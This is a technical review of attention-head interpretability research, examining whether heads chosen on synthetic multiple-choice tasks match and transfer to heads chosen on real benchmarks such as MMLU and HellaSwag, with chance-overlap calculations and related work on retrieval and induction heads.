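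Two of the examples that Tulchinskii and colleagues print have errors of this kind. An MMLU question about the temperature for storing frozen meat gives "0 degrees or below" as both option A and option D. A head that selects by content can't distinguish between them, so only a preference for a position or a letter can decide the choice. The HaluDialogue item about *The Rules of Attraction* names two actors, Swoosie Kurtz and Fred Savage, and both appeared in the film.

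HellaSwag has more serious problems. People wrote its right endings, and the original GPT model of 2018 generated the wrong ones. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions of the validation set and compared a sample of its judgements with those of human annotators. Only 1.1% of the questions had a wrong best answer and 8.0% had several correct ones, but 85.1% had wrong options that were completely implausible, such as a sentence recommending "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. Grammatical errors or typos appeared among the wrong options in 68.6% of questions and in the right option in 24.1%. A head could therefore do well on HellaSwag by detecting badly written text, without using the scene.

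### Right answers without the question

Researchers can test for this by removing the question and leaving only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four models on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. In 11 of the 12 model-dataset pairs, the model did significantly better than it would have by always giving the most common letter. The largest effect was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2-70B got 58.5% right, 33 points above that baseline.

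Chizhov and colleagues found that when they removed the scene from HellaSwag questions, 68% of model predictions stayed the same on average, and all ten models they tested still got 18% of the questions right. Most of these tests scored each ending separately, but models can also answer many questions without the scene when they see all the options and give a label, as in the work on select-and-copy heads. In that format, Qwen 2.5 32B scored about 92% with the scene and 70% without it. OLMo 2 32B fell further, from about 86% to 50%, so models differ in how much they use the scene.

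This makes the HellaSwag results for individual heads hard to interpret. The best head of LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 63.4% with the scene, not far above what LLaMA-2-70B scored without it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, prompts and numbers of options differ, but they are close enough to justify scoring the same head with the scene removed as a control. If its accuracy barely changed, the head would be selecting the most natural text. SSD doesn't have this weakness, because without the question even a perfect head would score at chance.

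Models that answer correctly without seeing the question can sometimes infer it from the options. Balepur and colleagues asked models to do this and then answer the question they had inferred. They examined 43 ARC items on which LLaMA-2-70B chose the right option this way and had written a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these cases, the inferred question had the same meaning as the original, so the model was doing something close to the intended task, though with much less information.

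Memorisation is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. Balepur and colleagues also gave the models questions in which all four options were the right answer or all were blank. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well on these, and the four models almost never beat the baseline. Chizhov and colleagues point out that many of the predictions that stayed the same when the scene was removed were wrong, which memorised answers wouldn't explain.

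These tests don't rule out other kinds of contamination. Shuffling the options would expose a head that depended on a memorised letter, because the right answer would usually move to a different letter, but not one that recognised the text of the right answer from training. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for the questions of 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and found that models tend to be more accurate on questions that appear online. Their automatic check for whether a question appears online agreed with human annotators in only 71% of cases.

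The same audit found that every HellaSwag question breaks at least two of 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. A broken rule doesn't always make a question invalid, though. For example, one rule is to avoid "none of the above", which Tulchinskii and colleagues had good reason to add to every question. None of these audits covers CosmosQA or HaluDialogue.

### Heads that carry a bias

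A head could have a large effect on the answers because it carries a bias, even if the benchmark is flawless. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, changed only the symbols that label the options, for example from A, B, C and D to i, ii, iii and iv. They tested five models on MMLU and on RACE, a reading comprehension benchmark. Accuracy varied by about 10 percentage points on average between the best and worst symbols. The largest gap was 25.9 points, for Mistral-7B on the easier part of RACE, where it scored 80.4% with letters and 54.5% with Roman numerals.

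To find the heads responsible, they used path patching, a form of activation patching. They ran LLaMA-2-7B on a question with one set of symbols and replaced the output of a single head with its output for the same question under different symbols, holding the other heads fixed. They then measured what share of the total change in the answer's score came from that head. Only a few heads accounted for more than 4%, nearly all of them between layers 15 and 25. The two strongest, (18,31) and (24,29), attended mainly to the option symbols. Heads with weaker effects tended to spread their attention over the text of the question and the options.

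A large effect in this experiment doesn't prove that a head is biased. The model has to output "B" in one run and "ii" in the other, so any head that helps carry the right symbol to the output will also have an effect. Removing the heads is a better test. When Yang and colleagues set the outputs of the 32 strongest heads to zero, accuracy on MMLU with Roman numerals rose from 25.5% to 32.5%, while accuracy with letters fell from 36.5% to 34.5%. The accuracy gap between the best and worst of four symbol sets shrank from 13.6 to 6.3 points.

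The heads therefore seem to carry both a bias and some useful information. An experiment that kept the heads supports this. Yang and colleagues amplified the difference between each head's output on a given question and its average output over many questions. Accuracy on MMLU rose above the original model's, to 38.1% with letters and 35.9% with Roman numerals.

Neither of the two strongest symbol heads is among the best heads for LLaMA-2-7B in the table above, most of which are in layers 14 and 15. This would make sense if some heads first select an option by its content and later ones turn it into a symbol. But the two research groups used different prompts and measures, and neither tested the other's heads.

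Permutation accuracy can't show which heads depend on particular symbols, because shuffling the options leaves the letters in place. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* shows the same limitation in models that answer questions about images. Its experiments controlled for option order and varied only the symbols and punctuation, in 48 combinations, yet the ranking of seven models changed often. On one benchmark, LLaVA-OV ranged from near the bottom to the top. Repeating the head selection on the real sets with numbers or Roman numerals instead of letters would show which heads are still selected.

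## Do the two sources pick the same heads?

Tulchinskii and colleagues report that several heads do well on both SSD and the real datasets. To judge whether that is a lot, we need to know how long the lists of top heads are and how many heads they would share by chance. The paper includes enough of its rankings to work this out for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

### The two lists for LLaMA-3.1-8B

One list contains the 30 heads with the highest QK-score accuracy on English SSD, with accuracies between 98.5% and 100%. The other contains the 17 heads that were in the top 5% on all four real datasets. The table shows both lists by layer, with shared heads in bold. The paper does not report this table or the overlap figures that follow, which were calculated from the published lists.

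| Layer | Heads on the English SSD list | Heads on the real-set list |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10, 24, 25, 26, 27, 28 | none |
| 12 | 14, 20, 30 | none |
| 13 | 2, 9, 10, 13, 16, 23 | none |
| 14 | **2**, 6 | 0, 1, **2**, 5, 20, 21, 22, 23 |
| 15 | 10, 26 | none |
| 16 | 17, 24, 25, **26**, 27 | 19, **26** |
| 17 | 21, **26**, 28 | 24, **26**, 29 |
| 18 | **8**, **9**, 18 | **8**, **9**, 20 |
| 19 | none | 23 |

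The lists share five heads: (14,2), (16,26), (17,26), (18,8) and (18,9). That is 29% of the real-set list and 17% of the SSD list.

The different cut-offs somewhat lower the number of shared heads. The top 5% of 1,024 heads is about 51, but the SSD list stops at 30. A longer SSD list could add shared heads but not remove any, though it would also raise the number expected by chance.

### How many shared heads to expect by chance

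Suppose someone drew both lists at random from the same pool of *N* heads, with *K* heads on one list and *n* on the other. The expected number of shared heads is *Kn/N*, and the probability of exactly *k* shared heads is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

where the brackets count the ways of choosing the lower number of heads from the upper number. With lists of 30 and 17 heads and a pool of all 1,024, the expected overlap is 30 × 17 / 1,024, or about 0.5. Five or more shared heads would turn up in about 7 of 100,000 random draws.

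However, most of those 1,024 heads were never serious candidates. Both lists come entirely from layers 11 to 19, which have 288 heads. Someone who knew only that useful heads tend to be in the middle of the network could have picked at random from those layers. The expected overlap would then be 1.8 heads, and five or more would match about 2% of the time. The five shared heads are therefore overwhelming evidence against random picks from the whole network, but only moderate evidence against random picks from its middle layers.

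A third comparison keeps the number of heads that each list has in each layer and randomises only which heads they are. In layer 14, for example, it draws two of the 32 heads for one list and eight for the other. The expected overlap falls to 1.4, because half of the SSD heads are in layers 11 to 13, where the other list has none. Five or more shared heads would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000.

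| Pool | Expected overlap | Probability of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 heads | 0.5 | 7 in 100,000 |
| The 288 heads in layers 11 to 19 | 1.8 | 2 in 100 |
| Same layers, with each list's count per layer fixed | 1.4 | 4 in 1,000 |

The pool of all heads is appropriate for testing whether SSD finds the right part of the network, which it clearly does. The other two pools are fairer for testing whether it finds the right heads within that part. By that test, SSD and the real sets agree more than chance would explain, but most of the heads on each list are missing from the other.

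Even the fairer pools may be too large. A head that does not attend to the ends of the options is unlikely to appear on either list, whatever the questions are about. If only 100 of the 288 heads attended to the options, two random lists from those 100 would share about five heads. Ruling this out would require counting the heads that attend to the options and using only those as the pool.

The lists also differ by layer, which an overlap count doesn't show. SSD selects 15 heads in layers 11 to 13, where the real sets select none. Nearly half of the real-set heads are in layer 14, where SSD selects only two. A plausible reason is that a repeated word is available to the model early on, but the model needs more layers to work out what a question and its options mean.

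### The best real-set head is missing

Head (17,24) was the only head in the top 1% on every real dataset, but it isn't on the English SSD list or among the 30 best heads for the Italian, French or Russian versions. Because of the ceiling effect, this is weak evidence that the two sources disagree.

The order of the English list shows why. Its layer numbers rise from 11 to 17, then start again at 11, then at 13, then at 12. We would expect this order if the list contained four scores (100%, 99.5%, 99% and 98.5%) and heads with equal scores were sorted by layer. The last entry, (12,20), would then be the only one at 98.5%, and any head in a later layer with the same score would have fallen just below the cut-off. The other three lists have the same structure.

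On this reading, head (17,24) could have scored 98.5% in English, 99% in Italian, 97.5% in French and 98.5% in Russian and still missed all four lists. The scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 items per language, so the head would have made between two and five mistakes in each. Its actual scores could be much lower, and publishing every head's scores would show whether they were.

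The overlap also depends on the language of the synthetic test. The Italian list shares four heads with the real-set list, the English one five, the French one six and the Russian one eight. Only (16,26) and (18,9) are on all five lists.

Part of this variation is unavoidable because SSD yields somewhat different heads in different languages. The English list shares 19 heads with the Italian list and 20 with each of the others. Since translating the same simple task replaces about a third of the list, a real benchmark shouldn't be expected to reproduce all of it. But five shared heads out of a possible 17 is still a much smaller overlap than the English list has with the translated ones.

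### Heads that share keys

Treating the 1,024 heads as separate units is also questionable, because LLaMA-3.1-8B uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Each layer has 32 heads but only eight sets of keys and values, so heads 0 to 3 share one set, heads 4 to 7 share the next, and so on.

This matters because the QK-score is the dot product of a query and a key. For two heads *g* and *h* in the same group, the scores for option *i* are

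$$S_g(i) = q_g^\top k_i, \qquad S_h(i) = q_h^\top k_i$$

The four heads in the group differ only in their queries. If the key at the end of the right option contains a strong signal that the option is right, any head whose query matches that signal can use it.

The lists show the clustering one would expect from this. The English SSD list includes heads 24 to 27 in both layer 11 and layer 16, and the real-set list includes heads 20 to 23 in layer 14. Each of these sets of four heads is exactly one group.

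The 17 real-set heads belong to ten groups, and the 30 SSD heads belong to 22. Seven groups contain heads from both sets. Layers 11 to 19 contain 72 groups, so if both sets of groups were chosen at random from these layers, they would share about three groups on average, and they would share seven or more about 7 times in 1,000.

The proportion of the real-set list that SSD finds therefore rises from 29% to 70%, partly because groups are easier to hit by chance. The improvement over chance is about the same as before in relative terms, but the group comparison shows that SSD can miss a head and still find the keys it uses. For example, head (17,24) is in the same group as (17,26), which is on the English list. Similarly, (17,28) is on the SSD list and (17,29) is on the real-set list, and they read the same keys with different queries.

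The clearest remaining disagreement is over heads 20 to 23 in layer 14, which are all on the real-set list but absent from the English SSD list. One of them, (14,21), does appear on the Russian synthetic list.

Whether to count groups or heads depends on the question. The unit should be the group when the question is where the model stores information about the right option, since that information has to be in the keys. For removing a head or finding what it contributes to the answer, the unit should be the head, because each head has its own query and its own way of adding its output to the model's running total.

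Shared keys also don't prove that two heads do the same job. One part of a key could signal that the option repeats a word from the question, while another part represents what the option means. A head whose query matches the first part would do well on SSD, and another head in the same group whose query matches the second would do well on MMLU. The seven shared groups could arise this way, so they don't rule out surface matching.

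### LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen

In LLaMA-2-7B, every head has its own keys, so there are no groups to consider. The ceiling effect is also less of a problem. The ten best heads on English SSD score from 99.5% down to 81.5%, so at least the larger gaps in the ranking are real.

Three of those ten heads, (14,24), (14,20) and (15,4), are also among the nine heads on the real sets' top-1% lists. If both lists were drawn at random from layers 8 to 18, where all these heads are, the expected overlap would be about 0.26 heads, and three or more shared heads would occur about once in 800 draws. The agreement is even closer for the four heads that Tulchinskii and colleagues identify as the most stable across the real sets when the prompt has no worked examples. The English top ten includes three of them, (14,24), (14,20) and (14,13), but not (14,26).

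But LLaMA-2-7B also has the clearest case of a head that ranks high on the SSD lists and is missing from the real-set lists. Head (8,8) is first on the English SSD list and third on the Italian, French and Russian ones, so its rank is unlikely to be an accident of one set of items. It is in layer 8, well before the real-set heads, which start in layer 14. Heads (12,15) and (12,10) are also in the English top five and on none of the real-set lists, but in the other three languages, (12,15) is in the top ten only in Russian and (12,10) only in Italian.

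Half of the English top ten heads are in layers 8 and 12, earlier than any of the real-set heads. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, half of the SSD heads also come in layers before the first real-set head. Two related models are a small sample, but the repetition makes it less likely that the difference is noise. The pattern suggests that SSD finds the heads that the real sets find, plus an earlier group that can handle repeated words but not real questions.

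For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the best SSD heads are in layers 16 to 22 of 28, closer to the end than in the LLaMA models. Tulchinskii and colleagues name three heads, (18,3), (20,4) and (21,11), that do well across the real datasets in the base model. All three are also among the best SSD heads in every language, in both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions, so the agreement isn't limited to LLaMA. Three examples aren't enough to calculate an overlap rate, though. That would require the full lists, including the heads that failed to match.

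### Ranking heads without the right answers

Both lists so far depend on knowing which option is right. Tulchinskii and colleagues also propose a measure, HeadScore, that needs only the questions. It rewards a head for attending to the options and for not always choosing the same one:

$$\text{HeadScore} = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a^{(j)}_{i}\right)\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\!\left[c_j \neq \hat{c}\right]\right)$$

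Here *M* is the number of questions, *n* is the number of options, and *a* is the attention weight from the last token of question *j* to the end of option *i*. The option that gets the most attention on question *j* is *c*, and *ĉ* is the most common *c* across all questions. The first factor is the average share of attention that goes to the options, and the second is the share of questions on which *c* differs from *ĉ*.

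Unlike QK-score accuracy, HeadScore is near zero for a head that ranks the options correctly but hardly attends to any of them.

In LLaMA-2-7B, the four most stable heads all rank in the top 20 on the real sets and in the top ten on SSD by HeadScore. One of them, (14,26), isn't in the top ten for SSD accuracy in any language. It enters the SSD top ten when heads are ranked by HeadScore instead of accuracy, so two lists can differ because of the scoring method as well as the questions. In LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the head with the highest HeadScore on the real sets was also consistently accurate on all four of those sets.

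Tulchinskii and colleagues conclude that widely useful heads can be found without labelled data. But for heads ranked below the top one, their evidence is mainly that accurate heads tend to have high scores. This doesn't show how many high-scoring heads are inaccurate.

An inaccurate head can score well because the HeadScore formula favors heads that vary their choices, whether or not those choices are correct. A head that always picks the right option on a balanced test chooses each of A to D a quarter of the time, so its second factor is 0.75. A head that picks at random among six options chooses each a sixth of the time, so its second factor is 0.83. If both give 80% of their attention to the options, the perfect head scores 0.60 and the random one 0.67.

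HeadScore is therefore most useful for narrowing the search. It could identify the heads that attend to the options, which form the pool needed for the chance calculation. A fairly small number of labelled questions could then separate the accurate heads from the erratic ones. On SSD, HeadScore saves no labelling work, because the rule that generates each question also determines the answer.

### Retrieval heads in long texts

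*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao, Yin and Durrett, 2025) makes a larger comparison, using three long-document tasks. It compares the heads used by models trained on synthetic versions of the tasks with those used by models trained on the real versions.

Tulchinskii and colleagues tested each model unchanged on two kinds of question, whereas Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of one model, training each further on a different dataset, and compared the copies' heads. Because every copy began with the same weights, head (14,2) in one corresponds to head (14,2) in another. Their results show whether synthetic training develops the same heads as real training, which is a related but different question from whether a synthetic test finds the right heads.

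They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, and extended the length of text that each could handle to about 32,000 tokens. They trained only the attention heads. The real tasks were:

- MDQA, in which one paragraph among many contains the answer to a question, such as the name of Don Quixote's horse.
- MuSiQue, in which the model has to combine three facts from different paragraphs.
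- SummHay Citation, in which the model has to say which two of ten documents support a statement.

Each task had several synthetic versions, which varied in their relevant information and surrounding text. The relevant information either read naturally or used short templates, simplified statements or made-up names. The surrounding text was either varied or a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky.

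The most artificial versions contained no natural language. In one question from the symbolic version of MuSiQue, the model has to find the TZAM of the UDPB of the ERQG of KVTJ. It must first find the entry KVTJ, where ERQG is FQDR, then the entry FQDR, where UDPB is BPUG, and finally the entry BPUG, where TZAM is XDPW. The question has the same three-step structure as a real MuSiQue question but requires no understanding of people or places.

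Zhao and colleagues found the relevant heads by looking at where each head attends while the model writes its answer. If the model is writing a token of "Rocinante" and a head attends most strongly to that same token in the passage with the answer, the head has retrieved it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the answer's tokens that it retrieves, averaged over all questions. A head that retrieves two tokens of a three-token answer scores 0.67 on that question. They counted any head with an average above zero as a retrieval head.

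For SummHay, where the answer is a pair of document numbers, a related "insight score" gives a head credit for retrieving text from the supporting passages.

### How closely the retrieval heads match

In the Llama model trained on real MuSiQue questions, 129 heads counted as retrieval heads. Training on one of the more natural synthetic versions produced 112, and training on the symbolic version produced 74. Zhao and colleagues report that the real-data list contained 76% of the heads on the first synthetic list and 82% of those on the second. For Llama, this share was at least 76% across all three tasks.

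The two lists share more than 80 heads, far more than chance would produce. Two random lists of 129 and 112 heads from the whole model would share about 14, or about 21 if retrieval heads came only from the last two thirds of the layers, where most of them are.

However, these percentages give the share of synthetic heads that are also real-data heads, so a short list can score well while missing many real-data heads. The lengths of the lists imply that the natural version's list includes about two thirds of the real-data heads, and the symbolic version's a little under half.

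The overlap is also much larger than the five-head overlap in LLaMA-3.1-8B, probably for three reasons. Zhao and colleagues designed each synthetic task to imitate the structure of a particular real one, whereas SSD is a single task compared with four different benchmarks. Their cut-off was much looser, so some lists included more than a tenth of all heads. All the copies came from the same model, so heads that already retrieved text before fine-tuning would tend to appear on every list.

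A list treats a head that retrieves 1% of answer tokens like one that retrieves 60%. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues also compared the full sets of scores. They treated the scores of all the heads as one long vector and calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors from two copies:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_h u_h v_h}{\sqrt{\sum_h u_h^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_h v_h^2}}$$

Here *u* and *v* hold each head's score in the two copies. The result is 1 if the scores are proportional and 0 if no head has a positive score in both. High-scoring heads contribute most to the sums, and no cut-off is needed. The same calculation would be less useful for SSD accuracies, because many heads score near 100% and would contribute almost equally.

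All the synthetic versions except the symbolic versions of MuSiQue and SummHay had a similarity above 0.66 with their own real task. The two real question-answering tasks, MDQA and MuSiQue, had a similarity of 0.84 in Llama, but MDQA and SummHay had only 0.44 when SummHay was measured by retrieval of the document numbers. So a good synthetic copy of a task can match its heads better than another real task does. As with the multiple-choice benchmarks, a researcher who wants to know which heads matter for one task can't simply use a different real task.

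### Whether a better match means better performance

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether models trained on synthetic data performed better when they developed more of the heads found with real data. For each version of the synthetic data, they calculated the share of those heads that also appeared in the model trained on it. They compared this share with the model's F1 on the real task, a score from 0 to 1 for how well its answers match the correct ones.

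For Llama, the rank correlation was 1.00 (identical orders) on SummHay and 0.75 on MuSiQue. For Mistral, it was 0.82 and 0.40. On MDQA it was weak for both models, at 0.22 and 0.16. These figures rest on only a handful of datasets per task. With five synthetic versions of SummHay, identical orders would come up by chance once in 120 tries. The cosine similarities were also strongly related to performance, which suggests that it matters how strongly a model uses the heads as well as which ones it uses.

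Training on synthetic data can produce most of the same retrieval heads as real data without improving performance on the real task. The most realistic synthetic version of MDQA had natural wording and varied surrounding text. After training on it, Llama had three quarters of the 157 retrieval heads that real MDQA data produced, but its F1 on the real task fell from 0.45 before fine-tuning to below 0.40. A less realistic version, which replaced real names with four-character codes, gave the best synthetic result at 0.49, while real data gave more than 0.80.

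Zhao and colleagues used two interventions to test whether the retrieval heads affected the answers. Blocking the heads with the highest scores lowered performance more than blocking the same number of random heads. They also used activation patching, inserting the outputs of certain heads from a copy of the model trained on real data into a copy trained on synthetic data. If a head matters in both copies but works poorly in the copy trained on synthetic data, patching should improve that copy's performance.

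The most striking result was for Llama on the symbolic version of MDQA. Patching 71 heads on both lists raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.73. Patching the same number of heads only on the real-data list lowered it to 0.43, and patching random retrieval heads gave 0.50. In this case, synthetic training had identified important heads but hadn't taught the model to use them well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that after synthetic training, earlier parts of the model may pass different information to these heads, so that the heads work on synthetic text but fail on real text.

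The paper concludes that patching shared heads works better than patching either of the other groups, but this is true in only 11 of its 17 comparisons for Llama. On one version of MuSiQue, patching shared heads reduced F1 from 0.29 to 0.19, while patching heads found only with real data raised it from 0.29 to 0.37. The results support the idea that shared heads are important, but they don't show that being on both lists reliably predicts which heads would improve a particular model when patched.

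### Induction heads in ordinary text

Real benchmarks are also an unusual kind of text. Most of what a language model processes isn't a multiple-choice question or a search through 32,000 tokens, so a head could rank highly on both SSD and MMLU and still do something else on most text.

Luger and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they looked for induction heads. Earlier researchers had scored heads on repeated strings of random tokens, which make it easy to see whether a head attends to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Luger and colleagues calculated the same kind of average attention on ordinary text instead. A head that scores well on their version copies under the model's normal working conditions.

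Even on real text, the score counts only repeated tokens as matches, so it misses heads that match more loosely. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. This is very similar to induction, with sounds in place of words, but it doesn't count towards the head's score because "gleam" hadn't appeared before. A ranking based on real text can therefore have the same bias towards surface matches as one based on synthetic text if the measure defines success as repetition.

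Ordinary text was more useful for finding out what else a head does. Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps the model track line width. Luger and colleagues looked at the head's strongest examples across ordinary text and found that it also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". A test of line widths would have correctly identified the head but would not have revealed these other two functions.

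The researchers then needed a controlled prompt to find the limits of the behaviour with years. They kept a sentence fixed, changed only the year, and found that the head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones. Neither the examples from ordinary text nor their analysis of the features involved had revealed that boundary.

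## Do heads chosen on synthetic questions work on real ones?

Two lists of heads can share few heads and still work about equally well, since several heads in a model may have similar functions. A transfer test directly measures how well the heads that rank highest on synthetic questions work when used to answer real ones.

### The test on LLaMA-3.1-8B

Tulchinskii and colleagues ranked all the heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B by QK-score accuracy on SSD and kept the top 5%, about 51 heads. For each real question, they averaged these heads' QK-scores for each option and took the option with the highest average. They compared the result with the model's own answers and with the single head that had scored best on about 500 labelled questions from the same real dataset. The table gives the accuracies without worked examples in the prompt. The last column, which isn't in the paper, is the share of the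 validation-chosen head's gain that the synthetic choice recovers:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{synthetic} - \text{baseline}}{\text{validation} - \text{baseline}}$$

| Dataset | Baseline | Heads chosen on SSD | Head chosen on real validation questions | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 61% |
| CosmosQA | 80.6 | 83.1 | 84.0 | 74% |
| HellaSwag | 38.8 | 49.1 | 63.4 | 42% |
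| HaluDialogue | 51.2 | 51.3 | 57.0 | 2% |

The SSD heads were chosen without any real answers, yet they clearly beat the model on three of the four sets. They did no better than the model on HaluDialogue.

The shares are imprecise because the gains on MMLU and CosmosQA are small. An error of half a point in the synthetic accuracy would move the MMLU share by 11 percentage points and the CosmosQA share by 15, so there is no real difference between 61% and 74%. The drop to 2% on HaluDialogue is too large for such an error to explain.

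The baseline is also easy to beat on HellaSwag, where PriDe, the correction for letter preferences, removes about 40% of the model's errors. PriDe doesn't need right answers either, and it beat the SSD heads on all four datasets, by less than 2 points on MMLU and CosmosQA, 7 on HaluDialogue and 14 on HellaSwag.

The SSD heads do better on permutation accuracy, which counts only questions answered correctly both before and after the options are shuffled. On MMLU they reached 53.6%, slightly above the validation-chosen head's 52.8% and well above the model's 48.4%. On HellaSwag they recovered about half of the gain. Part of this may come from the procedure, because shuffling the real options doesn't change the SSD ranking, whereas the validation method chooses its head again after the shuffle.

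Tulchinskii and colleagues attribute the weaker results on HellaSwag and HaluDialogue to longer options and to questions that depend on whether a text continues coherently, which SSD doesn't test. This is plausible, but one head reached 63.4% on HellaSwag, so the problem can't be a limit on attention heads in general. The explanation requires that the heads useful for judging coherence differ from those useful for matching a word. Comparing short and long options within each dataset would test whether length matters. Another possible explanation is that HellaSwag's wrong endings are badly written. A head chosen on real HellaSwag questions may be good at detecting them, and SSD gives no reason to select such a head.

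### One head against an average of 51

Both explanations assume that the gap comes from the questions used to choose the heads. But the methods also differ in that one uses a single head and the other averages across about 51.

Averaging can help if the heads make different mistakes, or hurt if the group contains many heads that don't work on the new questions. The second is a serious possibility here, because half of the 30 best SSD heads are in earlier layers than any of the heads that work across the real sets. If those early heads only detect repeated words, they provide little information about which reply suits a dialogue, but they still count towards the average.

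A few heads with large queries and keys could dominate the average and decide most answers. The method, as Tulchinskii and colleagues describe it, averages the QK-scores themselves, which are dot products with no fixed scale. Suppose two heads score option B above option A by 1 and 2 points, and a third scores A above B by 6. The average puts A ahead by 1 point, although two of the three heads scored B higher.

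Some evidence suggests that averaging fails to make full use of good heads. Head (14,2), one of the five heads on both the SSD and real-set lists, is also in the top 1% on HaluDialogue for every number of worked examples. So the group that gained nothing on HaluDialogue contained at least one of the best heads for that dataset.

To separate the two causes, one needs all four combinations of source and method:

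| | Single best head | Average of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen on SSD | missing | 49.1 on HellaSwag |
| Chosen on real validation questions | 63.4 on HellaSwag | missing |

If the average of heads chosen on HellaSwag also scored about 49%, the averaging would be the likely cause. If it scored above 60%, the likely cause would be SSD. The other missing result is harder to get because the ceiling effect makes the choice of a single best head on SSD arbitrary. It would be better to test each of the 51 heads alone on the real questions and report the whole range of accuracies.

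Those results would also show whether SSD is useful for making a shortlist. Someone could use a small number of labelled HellaSwag questions to choose one of the 51 heads. If that head scored close to 63.4%, SSD would be useful for narrowing down the candidates, even though it couldn't be used alone to choose among them.

### Adding worked examples

When the prompt contains worked examples, Tulchinskii and colleagues take the heads selected on synthetic questions and drop any that answered every example incorrectly. The examples come from the real dataset, so the choice of heads no longer depends on synthetic data alone.

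On HellaSwag, the SSD heads are 10.3 points more accurate than the model itself without examples (49.1% against 38.8%), but only half a point more accurate with four (63.7% against 63.2%). The heads' improvement with examples is therefore not a sign that the filter works, because the model improves more.

The filter probably isn't the main reason for the rise. It is strictest with one example, where a head that guesses among six options fails 83% of the time. With four examples, the same head fails all of them only 48% of the time, so more useless heads pass. Yet with one example the SSD heads scored just 51.0%, almost ten points below the model. More likely, the examples themselves help, since they come before the question and can change both the queries and the keys that the heads use. A single example is a noisy filter, though, and most heads would have passed if it was easy. Running the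 four-example prompts without the filter would show whether the filter contributes to the rise.

The SSD heads beat the model in eight of 20 comparisons, which covered four datasets with one to five examples. They never beat it on CosmosQA, where they were 1.7 to 2.6 points behind. Synthetic selection is only part of the problem, because the validation-chosen head beat the model in just ten of the 20. On MMLU with three or more examples, the SSD heads did better than the validation-chosen head, leading by 1.5 points with five examples. It is again unclear whether that lead comes from SSD or from averaging.

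### The same questions with new instructions

A head chosen on real questions may also fail to transfer, even to the same dataset with a different prompt. This happened on HellaSwag when Tulchinskii and colleagues added instructions to their prompts. For all four datasets, the table below compares the head chosen for the original prompt (the "fixed" head) with a head chosen again for each new prompt. Three of the instructions were ordinary, such as a request to think logically. Another 11 asked the model to imitate an emotion or play a fictional character while answering.

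| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Ordinary: new head | Ordinary: fixed head | Emotion or role: new head | Emotion or role: fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.2 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| CosmosQA | 82.6 | 82.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| HellaSwag | 67.9 | 58.4 | 62.2 | 47.8 |
| HaluDialogue | 58.5 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 50.2 |

The fixed heads remain accurate on MMLU and CosmosQA but lose accuracy on HellaSwag and HaluDialogue. The pattern is the same in the SSD test, and the losses are similar in size. On HellaSwag, keeping the old head under the emotional and role-playing instructions lowers accuracy by 14.4 points, and choosing heads on SSD instead of HellaSwag lowers it by 14.3. On HaluDialogue, the losses are 7.2 and 5.7 points, respectively.

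This weakens the case that SSD fails on these sets because it is synthetic. If the best head changes with the prompt, heads chosen on almost anything other than the exact prompt may do worse. The problem affected even the most widely successful head in the model, (17,24), which was the fixed head for HaluDialogue.

Tulchinskii and colleagues conclude from these experiments that their chosen heads are stable across a wide range of prompts. That is true for the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the fixed head stayed within about a point of the new one on HellaSwag and HaluDialogue and was often slightly better, but not for the base model or for LLaMA-2-7B-chat, where the fixed head lost 5.1 points on HellaSwag and 8.2 on HaluDialogue with ordinary instructions. If sensitivity to the prompt explains the poor transfer from SSD, transfer should be better in the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B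 than in the base model.

### Heads that check a logical conclusion

*Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment* (Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2025) extends the QK-score from multiple-choice questions to logic problems. Each prompt gives some premises and a statement, which the model has to label true or false. The answer options are now the words "true" and "false", and the score compares the query at each word with a single key at the end of the statement. The head's answer is the word whose query matches that key better.

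They chose heads on ProntoQA-OOD, a synthetic dataset about invented categories. One item includes the premises that Polly is an impus, impuses are shumpuses, shumpuses are numpuses, numpuses are zumpuses, and no zumpus is opaque. The statement to judge is that Polly is opaque, which is false. (The printed example ends with the answer "true", perhaps to show one of the two candidate answers.) Because the categories are invented, a model can answer only by following the rules. The researchers also included the negation of every statement, so half of the answers are true and half are false.

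Each version of the task had 600 questions for choosing heads and at least 1,000 for testing them. On held-out ProntoQA-OOD questions that needed five steps of a single rule, the best head of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 63.0% for the model itself.

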